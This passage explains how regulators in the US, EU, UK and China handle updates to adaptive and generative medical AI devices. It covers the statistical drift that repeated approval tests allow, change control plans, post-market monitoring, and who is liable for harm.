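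Applying a statistical test to each update makes large losses of accuracy unlikely but can still let small ones add up. Suppose the team releases a version only if the 95% confidence interval for its change in accuracy lies entirely above −2 points, and the standard error of that change is 0.5 points. A version that is truly 2 points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing, but one that is truly 1 point worse passes about half the time. If the team tests 20 candidates, each 1 point worse than the version then in use, it can expect to release about 10 of them and lose about 10 points of accuracy in total.

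Comparing each candidate with the original version instead would almost stop the decline after the first lost point, because the next candidate would be 2 points below the original and would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. Frequent updates weaken this protection. A system that tests a candidate every night runs 365 tests a year, and if every candidate were 2 points worse than the original, about nine would pass by luck.

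Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, accuracy often declined gradually under simple approval rules that did not control errors over the whole series of tests. Rules that did limited the decline and still approved most of the beneficial changes. However, they assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same, and models are often updated because one of these has changed.

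In its 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends comparing each new version of a model with both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the most recent version protects improvements made since the original. For example, if performance has risen from 88% to 95%, a new version that fell back to 88% could still pass a comparison with the original alone.

Both comparisons can let a poor update through if the original is out of date. Suppose the original is still in use but is now right for only 80% of patients because the hospital has changed. A candidate that is right for 79% could pass both tests. A fixed minimum of 88% would stop it, but would also stop a candidate that reaches 85%, which may be the best anyone can do if patients have become harder to classify. Letting the maker bring that case to the regulator would be sensible, since refusing the update leaves patients with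 the 80% version.

Small losses can also spread from one product to another. In the US, the FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later application, new devices can be compared with that version, so the standard can still change.

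These tests suit models that make predictions. For a policy that sends prompts, old records don't directly show how people would have responded to the new version. Developers could keep using the original policy for a small, random share of decisions as a continuing comparison. But the differences between the two versions may be small, and the earlier trials of walking prompts suggest that detecting them could take thousands of people.

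### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the paper's discussion of how devices may change after release. The maker may update or retrain the device, the model may keep evolving in use, or another company may update the foundation model, the general-purpose model the maker built the device on.

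The FDA is considering a range of controls. For some changes, the maker might only need to keep an internal record. For others, it might need the agency's permission before release. A change control plan could cover some changes that would otherwise need a new application.

A device maker may not know when a supplier updates its model. Covington notes that the FDA would still expect the maker to evaluate the finished device, and that the agency is asking which contracts or technical controls could help detect such updates. The agency also suggests letting suppliers file confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that these filings could include a commitment to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, however, so a maker would still need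 its own tests and, where possible, a contract that keeps it on a fixed version of the model.

Once a device is in use, the maker might have to repeat its original tests at intervals, watch for drift, and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. In return, the FDA might accept more uncertainty about the device's benefits and risks before approval.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies, and contained competing advice.

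Specialists who have written about the paper disagree about trading early evidence for later monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, months before anyone uses the product, and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. She notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice, and that the new monitoring requirements may need new legal powers. She also thinks the agency should first address how makers should set requirements for a device whose output varies.

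Whether testing before launch or monitoring afterwards gives better evidence depends on when a fault appears. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000 and has 50,000 conversations a week. A test of 3,000 realistic simulated conversations before launch would have a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous reply. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a week would take five weeks on average to find one, and by then about 250 people would have had one. Early testing is therefore much better for faults that exist at launch, provided the simulations can reproduce them. But it can't find a fault that a supplier introduces six months later, so monitoring is essential after launch.

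Formal rules may take some time. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Covington notes that the main guidance documents took years to appear after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

### Rules in the EU, the UK and China

In the European Union, a medical device that uses AI may have to comply with two laws. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, requires makers to show that a device is safe before they sell it and to keep collecting evidence afterwards. Lee and colleagues say the EU has limited options for approving adaptive changes in advance. Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, identify a lack of guidance on how to keep validating an adaptive algorithm.

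The AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk and sets rules for high-risk systems that keep learning during use. Under Article 43, such a system does not need a new assessment for changes that its maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment. This resembles the US plan, but it applies only to the AI Act's own assessment, so the same change could still need review under the device rules. Article 15 requires makers of these systems to reduce the risk of biased feedback loops, which can arise when a hospital refits a model on patients whose treatment the model has influenced.

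These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which should include most medical devices. Until then, makers can use regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities help them prepare to comply. Lee and colleagues emphasise that joining a sandbox doesn't exempt a maker from any substantive duty.

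The United Kingdom has its own device rules. Its regulator, the MHRA, worked with the FDA and Health Canada on five principles for change control plans, according to Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*. A plan should have clear limits, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent and cover the product's whole life. The regulators agree on this general approach, but the principles don't by themselves permit a maker to change a device. UK and US officials have also discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

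China is much stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reports that the Chinese regulator doesn't currently allow adaptive learning while a device is in use. The maker must lock the algorithm and treat updates as new software versions. A change to the algorithm itself normally counts as major and needs a new review. Retraining on new data counts as major if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance compared with the last registered version. The maker can handle smaller changes through its own quality system.

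This rule limits the build-up of small losses because makers always compare a new version with the last registered one. But the loss it allows depends on the size of the test. If a model is right 90% of the time and the maker tests the old and new versions on separate groups of 500 patients, accuracy can fall by about 3.7 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. With groups of 5,000, the limit is about 1.2 points. A clear improvement also counts as a major change, so the rule can require a new application for a better version tested on many patients but no review of a worse version tested on few.

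Read literally, the Chinese ban would also cover insulin pumps that re-estimate a patient's needs, though regulators may treat those as ordinary control systems. The practical result is that developers refit a shared model on a schedule and check each version before releasing it.

### Wellness apps and research trials

Whether device rules apply depends largely on what a maker says its product is for. US law defines a device partly by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The walking app probably falls outside the rules if its maker promises to help people walk more, but it is probably a medical device if the maker promises to lower the woman's blood pressure, even though the code and the nightly updates are identical. EU rules also exclude software for general well-being.

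It is less clear when a health chatbot counts as a device. Covington criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining which generative AI functions do. A chatbot may also start by giving general information and gradually move to telling a patient what to do, so the maker's description may not match how people use it.

Makers of wellness apps still have to follow consumer protection and privacy law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against false health claims, for example, and an injured user can sue. But regulators and courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and nobody outside the company normally checks an update before release. That may be acceptable for an app that might suggest a walk at a bad time, but not for a chatbot that discusses suicidal thoughts.

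In a research trial, an ethics board reviews the study before it begins, and the protocol fixes the algorithm's update rule and its limits. In the United States, investigators also need the FDA's permission to test a device that poses a significant risk. A trial of insulin dosing would probably need this permission, while a trial of toothbrushing prompts probably would not. Neither the board nor the FDA would normally review each set of parameters the algorithm produces.

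This oversight can end just as the number of users grows. If a company turns a trial app into a wellness product, the trial's ethics board stops reviewing it, and the monitoring staff may leave. The company should decide before launch who will take over the reviewing and monitoring, because the update rule can still go wrong in the same ways.

### The case for each approach

The main argument for locking a system is that the evidence applies to the product patients get. This matters most when mistakes cause serious harm but are hard to detect. In septic shock, for example, patients die for many reasons, so a nightly check would be unlikely to reveal that a new vasopressin rule was slightly worse than the old one. But a locked system can become outdated.

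A change control plan allows faster updates and requires the maker to commit to a pass mark before it knows how the new version will perform. Innolitics compares this to programmers writing their tests before their code, except that the regulator approves the tests. But the maker runs those tests itself, and the FDA doesn't intend to review a change again if it followed the plan. The public therefore depends on inspections and on the maker's honesty and records. A plan also can't cover problems that nobody foresaw.

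Gerke and colleagues argue for monitoring the whole system of care. A doctor may be allowed to overrule a model but have little practical freedom to do so if an insurer pays only for what the model recommends. Patients would then get different care even if the model were locked and passed every test. They also cite software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. US government payments encouraged its use in the early 2000s, but a later study found that doctors did no better with it and in some ways did worse.

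At its strictest, this approach would require a regulator to approve a model separately for each hospital, much as the UK's fertility regulator licenses individual clinics for certain techniques. Gerke and colleagues accept that no regulator could do this today. They suggest starting with user training, inspections, regular reviews of how people use the software, and studies of how staff respond to a model's advice. Three FDA officials, quoted in a presentation by their colleague Paulsen, have accepted part of the argument, writing that AI's performance should be monitored where people use it.

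Monitoring needs good data and trained staff. Lee and colleagues warn that hospitals differ widely in both, so the US approach may work best in well-funded ones. If regulators accept weaker evidence before approval because hospitals will monitor a device afterwards, patients in poorly funded hospitals may get the least protection. A fairer arrangement would require the manufacturer to pay for monitoring at a range of hospitals, including poor and rural ones.

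### Who is responsible for harm

Suppose the dosing app updates and raises a patient's recommended dose by a third. She takes it and has severe hypoglycaemia. People chose the update rule, the maximum change in dose, the test that the new version passed and the data it learned from, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for those choices, even though nobody chose or reviewed the parameters that produced her dose.

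If the software worked as designed but allowed too large a change, the maker's design is at fault. If the hospital's computers sent glucose readings in the wrong units, the hospital may share the blame, although the maker should have checked for impossible values. If a supplier changed the underlying model without notice, the maker may be able to recover money from the supplier, but the patient shouldn't have to work out which company caused the error.

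Asking a doctor to approve each dose isn't a sufficient safeguard, because a doctor can recognise an absurd dose but may have no way to tell that a plausible one is wrong. Holding the doctor fully responsible for such a mistake would protect the system's maker, which is in a much better position to prevent it.

A patient may also struggle to prove what went wrong. Lee and colleagues explain that US courts decide such claims case by case, which is flexible but leaves it unclear who will be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. They can also presume a defect in some circumstances, including, according to Lee and colleagues, when a maker can't show adequate documentation. A maker that failed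 to store the parameters the model was using at the time could find it hard to defend itself.

Freezing the model makes its decisions easier to reconstruct, but the maker is still responsible for it. Lee and colleagues note that the directive also expands makers' duties to update their products. A patient harmed by an old model could argue that the maker knew the model's performance had declined and should have replaced it.
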